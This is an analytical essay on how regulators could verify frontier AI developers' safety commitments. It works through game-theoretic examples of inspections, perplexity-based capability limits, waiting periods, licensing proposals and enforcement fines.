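Medicines regulators forbid the sale of a drug until its manufacturer shows that it is safe enough. Anthropic proposed something similar for AI in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the proposal to the US Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime.

How much proof a regulator should require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. The regulator should then approve a model only if it is at least 20/21, or about 95 per cent, sure that the model is safe. If it starts out 30 per cent sure, it needs evidence that is about 47 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A developer's assurance that is ten times as likely when the model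 is safe would make the regulator 81 per cent sure. If the model then passed an independent test that safe models are five times as likely to pass as dangerous ones, the regulator would be just past the 95 per cent threshold.

This option is hard on honest developers whose claims nobody can prove. No test can establish that a model lacks a capability, so a very strict standard amounts to a ban, while a loose one produces only paperwork. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. How much the burden demands of developers depends on how well officials can recognise bad reports and reject them.

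### Offering a choice that sorts developers

A regulator can sometimes learn more by letting developers choose how it treats them. Suppose it offers a choice between a thorough inspection with a quick decision and a long wait with no inspection. Inspection costs an honest developer 5, mostly in staff time, and costs a developer with something to hide 65, because the inspectors may find it. Waiting costs either of them 30 in lost sales, so only the honest developer would choose inspection.

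| Developer | Cost of inspection | Cost of waiting | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 30 | Inspection |
| Has something to hide | 65 | 30 | Waiting |

Only honest developers choose inspection, so the regulator does not need to know in advance which developers are honest. Inspectors therefore visit only honest companies and never find anything. They still have to look just as hard, because a developer with something to hide would choose inspection as soon as it became a formality.

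The regulator also has to be careful how it uses what it learns. If it responded to every request to wait with an investigation that cost the developer another 40, waiting would cost 70. A developer with something to hide would risk an inspection instead, and the regulator would learn nothing from its choice.

Trade secrets can make the scheme fail. If inspectors would see training methods that rivals want, inspection might cost the honest developer 35 instead of 5. Both developers would then wait, so the regulator would learn nothing and the public would get a safe model late. The regulator could separate the two again by lengthening the wait until it cost 50. But if secrets raised the honest developer's cost to 70, no wait would work, since any wait long enough to make the honest developer choose inspection would make the other developer choose it too. It would be better to make inspection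 cheaper, for example by barring inspectors from working for rivals.

A shortage of inspectors does the same damage. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, compares the risk to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. An honest developer facing that queue might as well choose the wait.

Weak inspection causes the opposite failure. Suppose the 65 is the ordinary 5 plus a one-in-two chance of losing 120. If inspectors find the problem only one time in five, the cost falls to 5 + 0.2 × 120 = 29. That is less than 30, so the developer with something to hide chooses inspection, usually passes, and gets its quick approval. This may be the more likely failure for AI, because current tests are poor at exposing hidden capabilities.

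### Turning promises into present facts

Nobody can check today whether a company will stop at a limit, but a numerical limit would let someone check whether the company has reached it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, on average, and a lower score means better predictions.

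The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores Pachocki published, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics below 0.8 and expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 0.99 typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, and a model at 0.70 about 50 per cent.

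Pachocki wants developers to commit to shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. As an example of a sufficient advance, he gives a successor to the current method, in which monitors read a model's written reasoning. An official could then ask a company for a score instead of wondering whether it would stop.

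OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed industry limits on AI tied to perplexity scores, but the proposal is some way from a rule that a regulator could check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date. Reuters found that he did not specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI also computed its scores on internal code that outsiders do not have, and Microsoft's AI chief says that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could respect the limit and still build something much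 stronger.

A developer could easily cheat by showing inspectors an earlier copy of the model, which would score worse on their tests and so appear to be within the limit. To prevent cheating, inspectors would have to watch the training itself and bring test material that the developer had never seen.

A cruder option is to require advance notice. SB 53 lets a company loosen its framework first and publish the change within 30 days. If a company had to give 90 days' notice before any loosening took effect, a regulator could learn from the current text what the company had to do for the next three months. Companies would be slower to correct their frameworks, though, and their lawyers would probably draft looser rules to begin with.

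Regulators could also ask developers for their plans in advance. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's explanation that the company did so to improve safety, not in response to an incident. The company says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, reprints a critic's suggestion that the company missed its schedule and then presented the delay as a safety measure. If a regulator had received Anthropic's training schedule in September, along with the conditions for starting, it could now judge which account fits better.

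### Taking the decision out of the developer's hands

The most intrusive option is for a public body to decide whether a company may train, use or release a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asks Congress to adopt most of this approach, though he still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The table compares the five parts of his plan, which relate to different claims of restraint, with Pachocki's limits.

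| Proposal | Claim it bears on | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use, as well as before release | "We use our unreleased models safely" | An official can compare the assessment with company records |
| Testing by an agency or licensed testers, with power to block a model | "Our model cannot do this" | The developer's own tests matter less, though absence stays hard to prove |
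| Evaluators inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's | "We have nothing stronger" | Evaluators can check it for as long as they stay |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | "We will not rush this model into research" | Unnecessary, and usage logs would show breaches |
| An agency that sets capability thresholds and blocks models that lack matching safeguards | "We will stop at the limit" | Unnecessary, provided the agency knows when a model reaches the limit |
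| Common limits on perplexity | "We have not reached the limit" | Checkable, given a shared test and honest access |

The essay also shows why such a law might be useful. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Anthropic itself would judge whether its belief had changed, and it would do so when it already had a finished model.

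Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, of only 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

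Their estimate depends on one model of a process nobody has observed. A wait can slow progress, and it also gives a regulator time. Auditors could often finish a basic test of a system in 60 to 90 days, which would let regulators check some claims that are now unverifiable. Fourteen days would often be too short, since OpenAI needed longer than that to classify its own Astra.

Congress is considering several related ideas. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article, relays a Reuters report that senators from both parties are negotiating a power to block the release of unsafe models, and that companies could challenge a block in federal court. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe looks imminent. According to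 Amuse on X, it would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to judge whether their frameworks, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. California's SB 53 has no such check on the quality of a company's own rules.

The drawback of this option is that officials make the mistakes instead. They would need expertise that few governments have, and they would face political pressure of their own. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules describes the overriding of state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on. Congress could easily pass a law with the same gap, which would create a power to block models without a reliable way of knowing when to use it.

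President Trump opposes strong regulation and can veto a bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

### Why a developer might want to be bound

A company that asks for rules may be trying to solve its own commitment problem. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer invests in safety first, and the second company can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, the two companies share the revenue, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

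In the paper's simplest example, the companies split revenue equally and face no rules. The developer brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.50, and each earns about 0.19. They would each earn 0.25 if the developer brought safety to 0.50 and the specialist then raised it to 1. The specialist can promise to do this, but once the developer has spent its money, the specialist earns the most by stopping at 0.75, which leaves the developer with only 0.125. The developer foresees this and does not make the larger investment.

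If the law requires at least 0.50 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without the law, because each can now rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device and point out that rational companies would pay to have it.

A safety rule can reduce safety if it binds only the specialist and sets too low a floor. Suppose the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the 0.50 the companies would achieve without it. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's earnings rise to 0.245, and the specialist's fall almost to nothing. If the companies split revenue equally, the paper's equations imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and that a floor of 0.38 would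 cut it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety for any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

A legislature that regulates only the hospitals and banks that use AI could therefore give developers a reason to do less. The model is a limited guide to claims of restraint because it assumes that the companies are partners and that the regulator can see exactly how safe the product is.

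For rivals, the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier gives a similar result. Each company earned 7 if both slowed down and 6 if both raced, but could earn 8 by racing while its rival slowed down. A fine of 2 for racing cuts that 8 to 6, so each company does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both then earn 7 instead of 6, and nobody pays the fine. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories' position in July as this kind of dilemma, in which a company that slowed down alone would lose out.

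### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the companies could simply slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his September reply of "go ahead" to Amodei and Altman. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies at the frontier, so they need nobody's permission to slow down, and that demanding their preferred rules in return would look like blackmail.

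Sacks has a point about short delays. Both companies have since slowed some of their work without a law requiring it, which a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not do. If their lead is as wide as he believes, each has less to fear from smaller rivals. But each still has the other to fear, and a six-week delay is little evidence of whether either would accept a year's delay.

Sacks also alleges regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios column, he calls Amodei's requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and says they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His fixed-cost argument is right up to a point. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning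 $100 million.

Size thresholds address much of this. Anthropic's June proposal covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Hot Air reprints a complaint that the computing threshold is far too low because today's leading models use about 100 times as much. A start-up that crossed it would still be exempt if it met neither financial test, but a company just above the revenue threshold could lose a tenth of its revenue to the same $50 million. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $5 billion that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

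Sacks also says that the evaluator METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent, and Hot Air warns that Anthropic's friends could end up auditing its competitors. A regulator can meet this objection by choosing the evaluators itself. Amodei's plan allows for government evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act has rules on assessors' conflicts of interest. Since a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, officials can ask whether each rule would work if the company proposing it were lying. Evaluators inside Anthropic would still be useful in that case.

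### Verification, secrets and companies that leave

Steven Koonin's doubt about verification is that AI training looks like ordinary computing from outside. This matters most for limits on projects that a government does not know about, and less for rules on known companies with inspectors on site. Even for known companies, a rule that officials cannot check constrains only honest ones. In the earlier example, a company that broke its promise faced losses of 250 if caught, so a one-in-ten chance of detecting internal use deterred it only while the gain was below 25. If evaluators inside the company raised the chance to one in two, that threshold would rise to 125. Regulators would therefore do well to secure access for evaluators first and write the strict limits on internal use afterwards.

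Inspection puts secrets at risk, and companies already limit access for this reason. Mowshowitz reports that the developers that promised evaluators employee-level access have not fully provided it, because they have intellectual property to protect. Amodei's plan would have developers share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. This reduces the risk to secrets, but it also gives spies more people to target. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, in which case it has better access to some of these models than American officials do.

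A company that dislikes the rules could move abroad, or lose ground to foreign rivals that never had to follow them. A country can apply its rules to any developer that sells there, wherever it is based, and few developers would give up the American market. Rules on internal use are easier to escape, because a company could train and run a model abroad and sell only its products at home. Hot Air adds that Amodei's proposed law would not bind Chinese laboratories, one of which has published the weights of a model that ranks just behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei's answer is to keep chips and chip-making equipment from China, which he thinks would preserve enough of a lead to allow some caution.

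International agreements and certification schemes must also attract members, since developers or their governments can decline to join. Suppose membership is worth 60 to a developer and following the rules costs 20. Breaking them secretly saves the 20 and earns another 40. Inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse one honest member in ten. If the fine is F, an honest member gets 40 − 0.1F on average and a cheat gets 100 − 0.5F. Members will be honest if the fine is above 150, and honest developers will join if it is below 400.

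If inspectors wrongly accused three honest members in ten, the fine would have to exceed 300 to deter cheating, but honest developers would refuse to join if it exceeded 133, so no fine would work. Better detection helps much more. If inspectors caught eight cheats in ten and still wrongly accused one honest member in ten, a fine of 86 would be enough to deter cheating. AI tests often give ambiguous results, so wrongful accusations could be common. A government that responded to every doubtful case by raising the fine might drive away the developers it most wanted to keep.
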